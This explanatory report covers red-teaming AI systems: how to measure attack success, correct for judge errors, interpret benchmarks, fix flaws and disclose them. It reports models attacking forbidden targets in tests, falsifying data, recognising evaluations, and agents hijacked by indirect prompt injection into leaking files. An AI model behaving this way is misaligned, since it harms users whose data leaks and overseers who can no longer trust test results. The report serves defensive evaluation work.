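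Security professionals could look for a qualification from certifying bodies such as ISACA, CompTIA, OffSec and ISC2. Nair recommends ISACA's AAISM, which covers AI security management and suits security leaders and governance staff. She also suggests training in NIST's AI Risk Management Framework and in ISO/IEC 42001, an international standard for managing AI. These would help someone run or audit a testing programme, but they are much weaker evidence that the person can break into an agent.

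The format of an examination matters as much as its title, because written questions test what candidates know, while a practical examination, in which they attack a working system, comes closer to the job. Nair argues that certificates give people a common language and structure, but she offers no evidence that holders find more flaws. A convincing study would give certified and uncertified testers of similar experience the same system with planted weaknesses, then compare what they found. An employer can run a smaller version by giving applicants a test system for an afternoon. A customer choosing a supplier can ask for a past report with the client's details removed.

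### Exposure to disturbing material

Bullwinkel and colleagues say that red teams need mental health resources and procedures that let people step away from disturbing material when necessary. Microsoft's team also uses research on wellbeing to guide its practices.

Automation doesn't remove this problem. When Feffer and colleagues reviewed some of the output from their automated attacks, they read accounts of murder, abuse and self-harm, and they warn that people who review such output face much the same exposure as manual testers. Automation can even give people more to read. Dreadnode's three-hour run produced 232 findings that the system rated as critical, and somebody has to check the ones that will affect a decision.

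A team can reduce the burden by using the judge model to label each finding by subject before anyone opens it, so reviewers know what to expect and can decline a category. The model can also group near-identical answers, so a person reads five examples instead of two hundred. The team should agree on these arrangements before testing starts, because a tester on a tight schedule may be reluctant to ask for a break. Neither Bullwinkel and colleagues nor Feffer and colleagues measured which protections work best, so a manager should also ask the testers how they are coping.

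### Testers from outside

Even a large company can't employ an expert in every language and subject. Siva Kumar (2026) announced Microsoft's External Red Team Alliance (EXTRA) on 27 July 2026 in *Enhancing AI security through global AI red teaming*. According to the announcement, many of the most serious failures require specialist, multilingual or regional knowledge that no single internal team can fully supply, and outside expertise is essential in many cases. Microsoft was promoting its own programme, but the admission is still notable because the company has one of the longest-established AI red teams.

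The alliance has two parts. In the first, Microsoft has given money to 18 university labs on six continents without telling them what to study. Pistorius (2026) reports a gift of $25,000 to the University of Washington for Emily Tseng's research, and NYU (2026) reports the same amount for its Alignment Research Group, which studies the longer-term effects of highly capable AI. If every lab received that much, the total would be $450,000. The lack of conditions partly protects the researchers' independence, although a lab that hopes for a second gift may still hesitate to embarrass Microsoft. Without conditions, Microsoft also can't count on any lab to test a particular product or language.

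The second part is closer to actual red teaming. Microsoft is building a network of researchers, practitioners and regional experts who can join its operations when the internal team lacks the right knowledge. In its announcement, Microsoft doesn't say how many people have joined, how it will pay them or how much access they will get. The network's usefulness will largely depend on those details. For example, a Hindi-speaking doctor who sees only finished answers can correct the scoring but can't suggest a better attack.

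A smaller company can use the same idea without setting up an alliance. If the email assistant's users write in Polish as well as English, the company could hire a Polish-speaking security tester for two days and ask a few Polish-speaking employees to use the assistant normally for a week. The tester would look for attacks that work in Polish, and the employees might notice problems the tester would miss, such as the assistant addressing an important customer too casually.

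## How should the results be measured and interpreted?

The red team's 9 leaks in 40 runs give an attack success rate of 22.5%. An attack success rate is the share of attempts in a defined test that produce a defined failure. Among only the emails that got past the filter, the rate is 45%. Some researchers would report 100%, because a single attacker who sent all 40 emails would have succeeded at least once.

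*Comparison requires valid measurement*, a paper from Microsoft (Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues, 2026), points out that published success rates usually count goals instead of attempts. A goal might be to get instructions for making a phishing website. Researchers often count a goal as met if any one of many attempts works, so they can raise the rate just by making more attempts.

### What has to stay fixed

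A success rate means little unless the testers fix and report five things.

| What to fix | In the email assistant | How a change would alter the result |
|---|---|---|
| Attempts | Ten runs of each of four emails | More tries at each goal would meet more goals |
| Attacker effort | Emails by testers who had read the system prompt | Weaker emails might never get past the filter |
| Failure definition | The assistant sends part of the planted file to an outside address | Counting runs in which it only opened the file would give 15 of 40 |
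| Judge | The reply tool's log | A judge that read only the summaries could miss a leak |
| System version | The release candidate, with automatic replies on | With automatic replies off, the assistant could not send the file by itself |

Chouldechova and colleagues show how unequal numbers of attempts can invalidate a comparison. An earlier study reported success rates of 89% and 31% for two jailbreak methods on Llama 2 13B Chat. The researchers collected 392 answers to each prompt under various sampling settings for the higher-scoring method and picked the most promising one, but collected only one answer to each prompt for the other method. A prompt that works only 1% of the time has a 98% chance of working at least once in 392 tries, so the comparison couldn't show which method was better.

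Repeating a prompt unchanged is a strong attack. When Chouldechova and colleagues sent unaltered harmful prompts to Llama 2 7B Chat 50 times each, with the randomness set high, 83% of the prompts worked at least once. In another study, the best of 17 specialised jailbreaks had scored 88% on the same model. The two studies used different judges, so the figures aren't strictly comparable, but anyone who sells a jailbreak tool should have to show that it works better than sending the same prompt 50 times.

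A study can also define failure badly. One of the "harmful" prompts in that second study asked for tips on using adult dating apps. The study also reported success rates above 80% for prompts about political activities, which it treated as violations of OpenAI's policy. Chouldechova and colleagues checked the ten prompts in that category. They found that answering one would clearly break the policy, seven were borderline and two were plainly allowed, so a high score on such a test is mostly evidence that the model answers ordinary questions.

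Whether a model refuses a request can depend on the version tested and the safeguards in place. SecureBio's *GPT-6.2 Astra Pre-Release Testing Report* (2026) describes tests of whether OpenAI's model would help someone evade biological screening. Variants with the full production safeguards refused throughout, but an early variant with the separate biological filters switched off rarely refused. After SecureBio reported this, OpenAI supplied an updated variant that refused every request, so the result for one configuration changed within about two weeks.

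### Searching for failures or estimating a rate

A benchmark estimates how often a system fails on a fixed set of inputs under fixed conditions. A red team searches for failures and changes its approach as it learns. One successful attack proves that a failure is possible, which may be all the owner needs to know before fixing it. But the share of attempts that succeed depends heavily on how the testers spend their time. If they find an email that successfully attacks an assistant early in the week and spend the remaining days trying variations of it, their success rate will rise sharply even though the assistant hasn't changed.

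*Insights into AI Agent Security from a Large-Scale Red-Teaming Competition*, from NIST's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI, formerly the US AI Safety Institute), reports both whether each model could be attacked successfully and how many attacks succeeded. More than 400 people made over 250,000 attempts to hijack agents built on 13 leading models. Every model failed at least once, so that result can't help a buyer choose between them. The number of successful attacks differed sharply between models, and more capable models were not consistently safer. Attacks that worked on the more robust models often worked on the weaker ones, but the reverse was not true. A benchmark made from attacks on a weak model will therefore tend to overstate the security of a strong one.

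Benchmarks can also favour new models over old ones. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), the safety report published with that model in September, describes a test using a fixed set of jailbreaks that attacker models had written to defeat earlier GPT models. OpenAI acknowledges that the earlier models' lower scores are therefore expected. Half the prompts came from an attacker model that OpenAI had kept out of Astra's training. This reduces the risk that Astra had simply learned to recognise that attacker's style, but Astra still had the advantage of facing attacks designed for earlier models.

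An older evaluation shows how large that advantage can be. In January 2025 the US AI Safety Institute published test results for an agent running on Anthropic's October 2024 release of Claude 3.5 Sonnet. CAISI's *Strengthening AI Agent Hijacking Evaluations* describes how the testers used AgentDojo, a free framework from ETH Zurich that simulates office work, travel booking, Slack messaging and banking. In each scenario a user gives the agent a legitimate task, and the agent comes across data containing instructions for a malicious one. The attack succeeds if the agent completes the malicious task.

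The strongest of AgentDojo's existing attacks succeeded 11% of the time. Staff from the institute and its British counterpart then wrote new attacks specifically for this model. They developed the attacks on a random subset of the office tasks and measured them on tasks they had held back, so the attacks couldn't succeed merely by fitting the tasks used to develop them. The strongest new attack succeeded 81% of the time against the same model, and the difference came from the effort people had put into attacking it. The new attacks also worked in the other three environments without being adapted to them.

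The 81% is nearly two years old and shouldn't be used as an estimate for current agents. OpenAI reports that on 1,810 attacks from Gray Swan, a company that runs attack contests, the estimated chance of at least one success in 15 attempts was 8.5% for GPT-6 Astra, compared with 27.0% for its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol. That is real progress on a fixed set of attacks. But the attacks came from contests held by April 2026, months before Astra's release, so the 8.5% is more comparable to the institute's 11% than to its 81%, and it doesn't show how Astra would do against people who had spent a week attacking it.

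### How repeated attempts add up

Suppose an attack has a 2% chance of working on each attempt, and the attempts are independent, meaning that the result of one doesn't change the chances of the next. The chance that one attempt fails is 0.98, and the chance that 50 in a row fail is 0.98⁵⁰, or about 36%. The chance of at least one success is therefore:

1 − 0.98⁵⁰ ≈ 64%

If each attack attempt has an independent 2% chance of success, the chance of at least one success passes 95% after 149 attempts. Sending 149 emails costs an attacker almost nothing, so even a 2% success rate may be unacceptable for an assistant that anyone can email.

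The calculation also assumes that every goal has the same 2% chance of success per attempt, but real goals differ. Suppose a test has 100 goals, and ten have a 20% chance per attempt while the other 90 have none. The average is still 2%, but after 50 attempts at each goal, an attacker will almost certainly have achieved only those ten, a success rate of 10% instead of 64%.

CAISI's figures show the same pattern. The testers took five malicious tasks with an average success rate of 57% and tried each attack 25 times. If each try had an independent 57% chance of working, the chance of 25 failures in a row would be less than one in a billion. The success rate would then have risen to almost 100%, but it rose only to 80%. Some attacks must have had a very low chance of working on any try, while others must have worked far more often than average.

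*Statistical Estimation of Adversarial Risk in Large Language Models under Best-of-N Sampling* (2026) gives a formula for how attack success grows with repeated attempts. It assumes that each harmful request has a fixed chance of success per attempt, and that these chances follow a beta distribution, which covers values between 0 and 1 and has two parameters, α and β. When the number of attempts N is large, the share of requests that have never succeeded shrinks roughly in proportion to 1/N^α. A small α means that many requests have a chance close to zero. If α is 1, doubling the attempts halves the share that have never succeeded. If α is 0.1, halving it takes about 1,000 times as many attempts. Two systems with the same one-attempt success rate can therefore have very different rates after 1,000 attempts, so a tester who expects persistent attackers should measure repeated attempts directly,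 at least for the most serious harms.

Independence can fail in other ways. An attacker who sees the replies can improve each attempt, which makes later ones more likely to succeed than the formula assumes. If the company blocks a sender after three suspicious emails, a fourth from that sender cannot succeed. Leftovers from one run, such as an instruction stored in an agent's memory, can also affect the next.

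### When a test finds nothing

Suppose the testers run 100 independent attempts and see no failures. The true rate could still be above zero, and the usual way to say how far above is to find the highest rate that would produce such a clean result at least 5% of the time. If the true rate is p, the chance of 100 successes for the defender is (1 − p)¹⁰⁰. Setting this equal to 0.05 gives:

p = 1 − 0.05^(1/100) ≈ 3%

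If an attack fails in all 100 independent trials, testers can say with 95% confidence that its success rate is below about 3%. This limit is approximately 3 divided by the number of trials, so lowering it to 0.1% would take about 3,000 trials with no successes. If the true rate were near 3%, an attacker with 50 independent attempts would have about a 78% chance of succeeding at least once.

The email assistant produced no misleading summaries in 40 runs, but with so few runs, the true rate could be as high as about 7%, even on generous assumptions. "No failures found" fairly describes that test, but it is far from enough evidence for a manager to conclude that misleading summaries don't happen.

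Similar trials provide less information than the same number of varied trials. If testers send ten emails ten times each, and each email always gets the same result, they have made ten observations, not 100. If no attack succeeds, the 95% upper confidence limit on the success rate is then about 26%, not 3%. This limit applies only to attacks like the ones in the test.

OpenAI tested whether GPT-6 Astra would attack systems outside its assigned task. The testers gave the model extremely hard hacking exercises and planted an easier, forbidden way to get the answer. GPT-5.6 Sol mounted a substantial attack on the forbidden target in 55.4% of runs, and Astra never did. OpenAI warns that Astra's rate of zero doesn't establish that it would respect every boundary in real use, because the test covered two planted services in one unusual kind of exercise.

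### When the judge makes mistakes

When few attacks succeed, a judge model's mistakes can outnumber the successful attacks. The judge's accuracy is measured by its sensitivity, the share of successful attacks that it catches, and its specificity, the share of acceptable outputs that it correctly passes.

If a judge has 90% sensitivity and 95% specificity, and the system it grades fails in 2% of attempts, then 1,000 attempts include 20 real failures, and the judge catches 18 of them. It also wrongly flags 5% of the 980 acceptable outputs, which adds 49. The measured failure rate is 67 in 1,000, or 6.7%, more than three times the true rate. Nearly three quarters of the flagged outputs are acceptable.

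Lee, Zeng and colleagues (2025), in *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations*, recommend a correction that epidemiologists have used since the 1970s for imperfect medical tests:

true rate = (observed rate + specificity − 1) ÷ (sensitivity + specificity − 1)

Here that gives (0.067 + 0.95 − 1) ÷ (0.90 + 0.95 − 1) = 0.017 ÷ 0.85 = 2%.

The correction works perfectly in this example because the judge's error rates are known. In practice, testers have to estimate them by hand-labelling a sample of outputs, and small errors in the estimate matter a great deal when failures are rare. If the testers believed the specificity was 94%, they would calculate a true rate of 0.8%, but if they believed it was 96%, they would get 3.1%. Estimating specificity to within one percentage point takes roughly 1,800 hand-labelled acceptable outputs. A corrected rate is hard to trust without a confidence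 interval that includes this uncertainty, such as the one Lee and colleagues give.

When failures are rare, another method often takes less work. A person can read the 67 flagged outputs, find the 18 real failures and divide 18 by the judge's sensitivity of 90%, which again gives 20. The testers still need to estimate how many failures the judge misses, so they should also run it on a set of known failures.

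Comparisons between systems are more fragile, because a judge can make different errors on different systems. Chouldechova and colleagues give an example with two systems that both fail half the time and a judge that is 80% accurate on each. The judge's mistakes are mostly false alarms on one system and more evenly split on the other. The measured failure rates are therefore 60% and 46%, although the systems are equally safe. Researchers noticed a similar problem in practice when their judges often mistook a distinctive safe response of Claude 2.1 for a harmful one, but rarely made the same mistake with other models.

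Applying one correction to both systems can make the comparison less accurate. *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (Fiedler, 2026) tested this with exam questions instead of attacks, using two small models and two judges. The denominator of the correction formula, sensitivity plus specificity minus 1, measures how informative a judge is. A score of 1 is perfect and 0 is no better than guessing. In mathematics, one judge scored 0.64 on the first model's answers and 0.67 on the second's, which is close enough to share a correction. In biology, the same judge scored 0.18 and 0.53, and sharing a correction could produce a confident but false result that the weaker model was better.

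Fiedler recommends that testers measure the judge's quality separately for each tested model and publish the results before anyone relies on a corrected comparison. This removes some of the savings from using a model as judge, but skipping it risks choosing the less safe product.

### Scale's cyber-misuse test

*How to Red Team an AI Model for Cyber Misuse* (Oathout, Rodriguez and Masciangioli, 2026), published by the AI company Scale on 24 November, illustrates both good scoring and the limits of a single figure. In September, Scale ran 1,849 human-written prompts against six models to compare them. The prompts cover eight kinds of attacker capability, such as reconnaissance and data theft, and 20 tactics for getting a model to cooperate. A judge model recorded a violation if an answer was meant for attack and specific enough to act on.

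The leading open-weight model, whose weights anyone can download, produced violations on 44% of the prompts. Every closed frontier model stayed under 16%, and the two best stayed under 1%. Scale sells this kind of testing to AI developers, companies and public bodies, so it has an interest in showing that models differ and that testing reveals the differences.

The gap between 44% and 16% is too large to be due to chance, since the random error on 44% of 1,849 prompts is only about two percentage points either way. Ordinary judge error wouldn't explain it either. Correcting for the judge in the example above would give rates of about 46% and 13%. A bigger limitation is that each prompt was a single message, while a real attacker can rephrase a refused request or spread it over a long conversation. The models with rates under 1% might do much worse against such an attacker. The 44% rate also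 comes from one model and may not hold for open-weight models in general.

Scale's scoring method is worth copying, though. Graders score the user's request before they see the answer because, as Oathout and colleagues explain, the same prompt looks more malicious after a dangerous answer than after a harmless one. They then score how much closer the answer brought the user to causing harm, based on what the user would still have to supply. Working code brings the user closer than an explanation does, because the user only has to find a target and no longer has to write the code. Graders score the conversation as a whole, so three harmless-looking fragments that combine into a working tool are scored as that tool.

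The two scores together set the severity, from P0 (critical) through P1 (high) to P2 (medium). A working vulnerability scanner is a medium finding if the user wanted to check their own code, and a critical one if the user named a target. This rating is a good measure of how badly the model misjudged the request but a weaker measure of damage, because a criminal who pretends to be checking their own code gets the same scanner and does the same harm as one who names a target.

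### Severity and wrongful refusals

An average success rate can hide the failures that matter most. The five malicious tasks behind CAISI's 57% success rate ranged from sending a harmless email to an untrusted recipient to stealing the user's five largest files, deleting the originals and demanding a ransom. Downloading and running a malicious script had a high success rate and severe consequences. Stealing files had a low success rate but would have done much more damage than a stray email. CAISI recommends looking at each task separately. The report on the email assistant should likewise list leaked files (9 failures in 40 runs) separately from replies to the wrong Anna (4 in 30), because an average would not show how often either problem occurred.

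A model can also achieve a low attack success rate by refusing everything. This is a particular problem in cybersecurity, where most people who ask a model for help are developers, students and defenders. Oathout and colleagues therefore count a refused legitimate request as a failure. They write four versions of each topic and check that the model becomes more cautious as the risk rises. OpenAI likewise reports that GPT-6 Astra handles harmful requests more safely than its predecessors and refuses fewer harmless ones.

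Filters need the same check. If the company's 400 employees each receive 50 legitimate emails a day, a filter that wrongly blocks 1% of them blocks 200 messages daily. The company could count how many of the red team's 40 harmless control emails the filter blocks, but 40 emails are far too few to measure a 1% rate.

### Models that recognise a test

All of these calculations assume that a system behaves the same way in a test as in use. That assumption has become harder to defend, because current models often recognise that they are being tested.

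Evidence that a model recognises a test comes mostly from its chain of thought, the reasoning it writes before it answers. Apollo Research, an organisation that tests models for deception, examined GPT-6 Astra for OpenAI. At the second-highest reasoning setting reported, Astra wrote that it was being evaluated in 41.1% of samples, compared with 27.7% for GPT-5.5 at the same setting. At the highest setting, Astra's figure was 50.6%. A model could also recognise a test without writing that it has, so the true share may be higher.

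In one of Apollo's simulated research tasks, Astra falsified data in 17 of 10,000 runs, and in none of 20,000 further runs in which the prompt explained the harm that false data would cause. By the rule above, the rate with that explanation is below about 0.015%. Apollo nevertheless concluded that the low rates of misbehaviour in its tests were not substantial evidence about the model either way, because Astra often recognised the tests and Apollo had little time. More runs would reduce the random error but would not stop Astra from recognising the tests.

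A model that thinks it is being tested may behave well because it expects to be graded, or badly because it believes nothing in the simulation is real. The UK AI Security Institute put Astra in simulated hacking exercises where internet access seemed to have been left on by accident. When the instructions didn't mention the internet, the model took malicious actions against outside targets in 60 of 499 samples (12%). When they ruled out internet use more explicitly, it did so in 2 of 500. Astra often considered that the environment might be simulated, and sometimes correctly spotted flaws in the simulation. The institute doesn't yet know how much this affected its actions, so the 12% figure could overstate how often the model would take such actions on a real network.

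The problem seems to be growing. OpenAI's *GPT-6.2 System Card* (17 November 2026), as quoted in Mowshowitz's *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* (2026), reports that GPT-6.2 Astra showed more signs of recognising evaluations than GPT-6 Astra. The two models scored about the same on most alignment tests, which check whether a model does what its developer intends. Mowshowitz argues that similar scores on increasingly misleading tests mean OpenAI is losing ground. That may be right, but the scores alone can't settle it, because greater awareness makes them harder to interpret whether the model's real behaviour has improved or worsened.

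Testers can make models less likely to recognise a test by making it more like real use. For GPT-6 Astra, OpenAI took 54,218 past tasks from its own employees' coding sessions and had the model redo the last step of each with simulated tools. Astra's reasoning showed awareness of a test in 9.6% of these, far below Apollo's figures, though the two organisations used different tasks. Serious misbehaviour was 53% less frequent than with GPT-5.6 Sol. When OpenAI excluded every case where either model mentioned a test, the reduction was about 57%, so stated awareness doesn't seem to explain the improvement, though unstated awareness still could.

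A monitoring model raised 34 serious flags for Astra and 73 for Sol. At such low rates, a monitor that wrongly flagged one harmless task in 2,000 would produce about 27 false flags, so people should read the flagged cases before anyone quotes the rate.

A company with an email assistant can't inspect a commercial model's full reasoning, but it can make its test mailbox look real by surrounding the malicious email with ordinary newsletters, attachments and unfinished conversations. After launch, it can also compare the test results with the assistant's logs. If the assistant asks for confirmation in nearly every test but hardly ever in real use, the test results are a poor guide to what it will do with real mail.

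## What happens after a flaw is found, and do the fixes last?

Once the red team shows that a stranger's email can make the assistant send out a confidential file, the company has to respond, even if only by recording that a manager has accepted the risk. Some responses remove the attacker's path to the file, and others only make that path harder to use.

| Response | In the email assistant | Path to harm |
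|---|---|---|
| Retraining | The developer trains the model to ignore instructions in emails | Harder to use |
| Filtering | A classifier blocks suspicious emails or replies | Harder to use |
| Narrower permissions | The company removes the reply tool or the access to shared files | Removed for that tool or those files |
| Isolation | A separate copy of the model, with no tools or files, reads strangers' mail | Removed if nothing else crosses the boundary |
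| Human approval | The employee confirms every message before it leaves | Harder to use, because people approve things they haven't read |
| Monitoring | Security staff get an alert about replies to unfamiliar addresses | Still open, but the attack may end sooner |
| Withdrawal | The company switches the assistant off | Removed until someone switches it on again |
| Acceptance | A named manager accepts the residual risk | Unchanged |

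A fix removes an attack path if the attack still fails when the model does exactly what the attacker wants. Bullwinkel and colleagues advise assuming that a model that reads untrusted text can produce any output and reveal any private information in its input. Retraining and filtering make a bad output less likely, but removing the reply tool works even if the model writes a perfect request to send the file, because the software cannot carry it out.

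Removing one path can leave another open, such as the display that EchoLeak used to get data out of Copilot. The company also loses a feature when it removes a tool, so it may be tempted to use a filter instead.

Filters can also block harmless requests, which mostly affects legitimate users. *Claude Mythos 5.2 arrives with stronger bug hunting and less sandbox-breaking behavior* (Pogorelec, 2026) reports that Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 blocked 55% fewer requests than its predecessor in early tests. It also reports that Anthropic considers the new safeguards just as strong, which would mean that many of the old blocks added no protection.

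Retraining can change behaviour that nobody meant to change. Beam's developers trained the model on tasks in which it sometimes had to ask a simulated user for missing information. According to the *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026), the model then started asking unnecessary questions in other conversations, and the developers had to add penalties to stop this.

Changing a system prompt is much quicker than retraining a model. Anthropic measured the effect of a system prompt in its September 2026 safety report on Claude Fable 5.1. In simulated long conversations about suicide and self-harm, the model behaved appropriately 60% of the time without a system prompt and 94% of the time with the default prompt of claude.ai, Anthropic's chat service. The margins of error were 14 and 7 percentage points, so the improvement is real but its size is uncertain. Across all topics, refusals of harmless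 requests rose only from 0% to 0.34%. But companies that build products on the model don't get this prompt automatically, and Anthropic encourages them to add comparable safeguards.

Withdrawal is often temporary. OpenAI paused a large training run after introducing new safety and security requirements, and restarted it on 28 August 2026.

### Rounds of attack and repair

Microsoft put its Phi-3 language models, released in 2024, through repeated rounds of attack and repair, which it calls a break-fix cycle. In each round, the red team looks for failures, and the developers retrain the model or add other safeguards. The rounds continue until the model withstands a wide range of attacks. Bullwinkel and colleagues warn that a fix can introduce new risks. They suggest that "purple teaming", which continually combines attack and defence, may make a system harder to attack than a single round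 does.

The cycle stops when the testers run out of attacks that work, but outside attackers may still have others. Microsoft's testers also found that the larger Phi-3 models were generally better at following instructions. This makes a model more useful but may make it easier to jailbreak, so developers can't simply remove the weakness through training.

New models need to be retested for old flaws, because an upgrade may bring back a problem the company had already dealt with. Anthropic's reviewers found Mythos 5.1 somewhat more susceptible than Mythos 5 to harmful requests framed as something legitimate, such as an academic exercise.

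Suppose our fictional company first tries a simple fix and adjusts its filter to catch the two emails that got through. The testers repeat the original 40 runs and see no leaks. They then write six new emails, run each one ten times and get 7 leaks in 60 runs, because the filter now blocks the two original emails but the weakness they exploited is still there.

The company then rewrites the software so that it can't send a message until the employee presses a button. Much of the retest is ordinary software testing, since programmers can check whether any part of the code sends a message without the button press. The red team still has to find out whether employees press the button without reading the message.

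### How well do defences hold up?

*Security Challenges in AI Agent Deployment* (2025), from Gray Swan and the UK AI Security Institute, describes the largest public test of agents so far. Between 8 March and 6 April 2025, almost 2,000 people competed for $171,800 in prizes by attacking agents built on 22 leading models. The organisers created 44 simulated deployments with tools and explicit policies. An attack succeeded if it made the agent break a policy, for example by disclosing another patient's medical records. Automated judges made the first decision, and human experts could review appeals.

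The contestants made about 1.8 million attempts, and more than 62,000 succeeded. Every model failed repeatedly on every kind of behaviour tested. Indirect injection succeeded in 27.1% of sessions, compared with 5.7% for direct attacks.

The organisers then selected 4,700 attacks and ran them against 19 models, including two that hadn't been in the contest. Most models broke their policies in nearly every scenario within 10 to 100 attempts. Switching to a model that the attackers had never seen therefore gave little protection in 2025.

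In *The Attacker Moves Second* (2025), Nasr, Carlini and colleagues, from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and elsewhere, tested 12 published defences against jailbreaks and prompt injection. Most of the original papers had reported attack success rates near zero, but adaptive attacks beat most of the defences more than 90% of the time.

| Kind of defence | Example | Success rate of adaptive attacks |
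|---|---|---|
| Extra instructions in the prompt | Spotlighting, which marks untrusted text from outside | Above 95% |
| Training on known attacks | MetaSecAlign | 96%, compared with 2% for fixed attacks |
| Filters | Protect AI, PromptGuard and Model Armor | Above 90% |
| Filters | PIGuard | 71% |
| Checks that the attacker doesn't know about | MELON | 76%, or 95% if the attacker knows the design |

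More than 500 people also attacked the defences in an online contest. On a selected set of scenarios, an automated attack succeeded 69% of the time, while the contestants collectively succeeded in every scenario.

These results are a strong reason not to trust a defence tested only on a fixed list of attacks. They may overstate the danger to an ordinary company, because the attackers had plenty of computing power and, in the automated tests of filters, could see the filter's confidence score. Someone emailing the company's assistant would not see the score, or even whether the filter had flagged the message. Nasr and colleagues still consider filters useful against unsophisticated attacks. None of the 12 defences worked by permanently removing a tool or a permission, so the study shows very little about fixes of that kind.

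CAISI's findings on agent hijacking, discussed earlier, came from a later Gray Swan contest. *How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?* (Dziemian, Lin and colleagues, 2026) reports success rates from 0.5% of attempts for Claude Opus 4.5 to 8.5% for Gemini 2.5 Pro. In most scenarios, an attack also had to leave no sign in the agent's final answer that would alert the user. The contestants could see the conversation and the target action in advance, which real attackers usually can't. But the number of successful attacks on each model rose roughly in proportion to the number of attempts, so the contestants didn't seem to be running out of ideas.

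Models released since then have done considerably better on this kind of test. The Decoder's *Claude Opus 4.5 resists prompt injections better than rivals* reports that strong attacks on Opus 4.5 in a Gray Swan benchmark succeeded 4.7% of the time on a single attempt, 33.6% within ten attempts and 63% within 100. On the benchmark built from the 2025 contest, *Prompt Injection Robustness* gives a success rate against Claude Mythos Preview, a 2026 model, of 0.1% on a single attempt and still near zero after 100. In June 2026, Anthropic reported that Mythos 5, the successor to Mythos Preview, had the best result yet on a Gray Swan benchmark for prompt injection.

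Resisting a hundred attempts is real progress, but the benchmark consists of old attacks. New attacks could succeed much more often, as they did against Claude 3.5 Sonnet.

The results also depend heavily on how the attack reaches the model. *GPT-6 Sol Scores 97.13% on Indirect Injection Defense* (Cross, 2026) reports that OpenAI's GPT-6 Sol resisted 99.99% of direct injections but 97.13% of indirect ones, so about one indirect attack in 35 worked. *OpenAI’s GPT-5.6 Tests Show Prompt-Injection Gains and Agent Risks* (TechRepublic, 2026) describes the same pattern in an earlier OpenAI model.

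VentureBeat reports an even larger contrast for Claude Opus 4.6, released in February 2026. In a restricted coding environment, all 200 attempts failed. When the model operated a graphical interface without extra safeguards, a single attempt succeeded 17.8% of the time. Given 200 attempts, an attacker succeeded at least once 78.6% of the time without the safeguards and 57.1% of the time with them. A company choosing a model for an email assistant should therefore ask the developer for indirect injection results that cover many attempts and include the safeguards the company will use.

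### Is red teaming security theatre?

In *Red-Teaming for Generative AI* (2024), Michael Feffer, Anusha Sinha and colleagues reviewed research papers and real exercises. They found that red teaming varied widely in its purpose, its target, the testers' resources and the decisions that followed. They accepted that companies might use it effectively in private, but argued that treating it as a cure for every risk verges on security theatre, meaning visible measures that reassure people without making them much safer.

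The charge is fair when a supplier announces that it has red-teamed a product but won't say what the testers found or what changed. It is much weaker when a finding leads the supplier to remove a permission. Feffer and Sinha evidently don't think AI red teaming is worthless, since they co-wrote the 2025 paper that proposed merging it with cyber red teaming.

Bullwinkel and colleagues argue that no system is completely secure, so the aim should be to make an attack cost more than it is worth. They cite theoretical work showing that if a model has any chance of producing an output, some long enough prompt will elicit it. Developers can't reduce that chance to zero for every harmful output, but they can make such prompts harder to find.

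Simple arithmetic shows when this works. If each attempt costs an attacker c and succeeds with probability p, the expected cost of one success is c/p. The attack is worthwhile if this is less than V, the value of what the attacker gains:

c/p < V

Suppose a stolen takeover price is worth $10,000 to an attacker, and a fix lowers the success rate from 22.5% to 0.3%. If each attempt costs $1, the expected cost of a success rises from about $4 to $333, so the attack is still profitable. If the company also blocks each sender after one suspicious email, and each new, convincing account costs $50, the expected cost rises to nearly $17,000, which deters an attacker who wants only the money. Lowering the success rate may achieve very little without monitoring or something else that makes failed attempts expensive.

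Nasr and colleagues show that many defences fail against a determined attacker with plenty of resources. This doesn't refute the argument about cost, because they deliberately didn't study how hard each defence was to break. Someone would still have to measure how much time and money each defence adds to an attack. In January 2025, Bullwinkel and colleagues themselves described the cost of jailbreaking most models as low.

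Tests can't show whether red teaming reduces real incidents. OpenAI comes closer than most by testing GPT-6 Astra on difficult requests drawn from real use, and it reports that the model's responses were safer than GPT-5.6 Sol's. This is good evidence that the newer model is better, but it doesn't show how much of the improvement came from red teaming or whether fewer people were harmed.

A convincing study would take many similar deployments, randomly choose half for red teaming and repair before launch, and compare serious incidents over the following year. Both halves would need the same monitoring, because a company that had just been red-teamed might otherwise notice and report more attacks. If 2% of untested deployments had a serious incident each year and red teaming halved that, the study would need roughly 2,300 deployments in each group for an 80% chance of detecting the difference.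 A cloud provider or an insurer might be able to run a study this large, but very few other companies could.

Investigators could gather weaker evidence much sooner by comparing each incident with earlier red-team reports. If attackers mostly used flaws that testers had found and managers had left unfixed, the testing was good but the follow-up was poor. If testers had never found those flaws, the testing would need to change.

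### Who needs to know about a flaw?

Coordinated vulnerability disclosure is simplest when one company owns the faulty code. The finder reports the flaw privately, the owner fixes it, and the details become public on agreed terms. An AI flaw may have no complete fix, and the same weakness may exist in hundreds of products.

Sinha and colleagues suggest treating an unpatchable weakness as a class and each way of exploiting it as a separate vulnerability. Computer security already catalogues both. Common Weakness Enumeration (CWE) lists types of weakness, and Common Vulnerabilities and Exposures (CVE) lists particular flaws in particular products. For example, Microsoft could close the entry for EchoLeak (CVE-2025-32711) after fixing Copilot, but nobody could close the class it belongs to, indirect prompt injection.

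In July 2026, four research teams broke AI agents in four different ways within ten days. One attack targeted Claude for Chrome, and another used poisoned memory. In *AI agent security*, Constantin (2026) traces all four to the same underlying flaw. Four separate patches could all work and still leave a fifth agent exposed. A report should therefore describe both the attack and the class of flaw it exploited, so that other companies can check their own products.

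The training-data leak that OpenAI patched later appeared in Google's models, which shows the risk of telling only one company about a flaw. Nasr, Carlini and other researchers reported the leak to OpenAI in August 2023 and published it 90 days later. They distinguished the exploit, a particular kind of request, from the vulnerability, the model's memorisation of its training data. Blocking the request stopped the exploit but left the memorised data in the model. Other developers whose models had memorised data needed the warning too.

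Sinha and colleagues expect unpatchable flaws to need longer disclosure periods and coordination among more parties. For the email assistant, those parties would include the model's developer, the supplier of the mail connector and perhaps other companies using the same design. The developer can tell its customers about a fix they have to apply themselves, such as a new system prompt, but if the model's weights are open, it may have no list of customers to contact.

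Dziemian and colleagues gave each participating developer the attacks on its own models and on open-weight models, and gave the UK and US government institutes everything. They published only 95 attacks, all of which worked on the open-weight model Qwen and on none of the closed models. This was a reasonable compromise between secrecy and open research, but it protected users of closed models more than users of Qwen.

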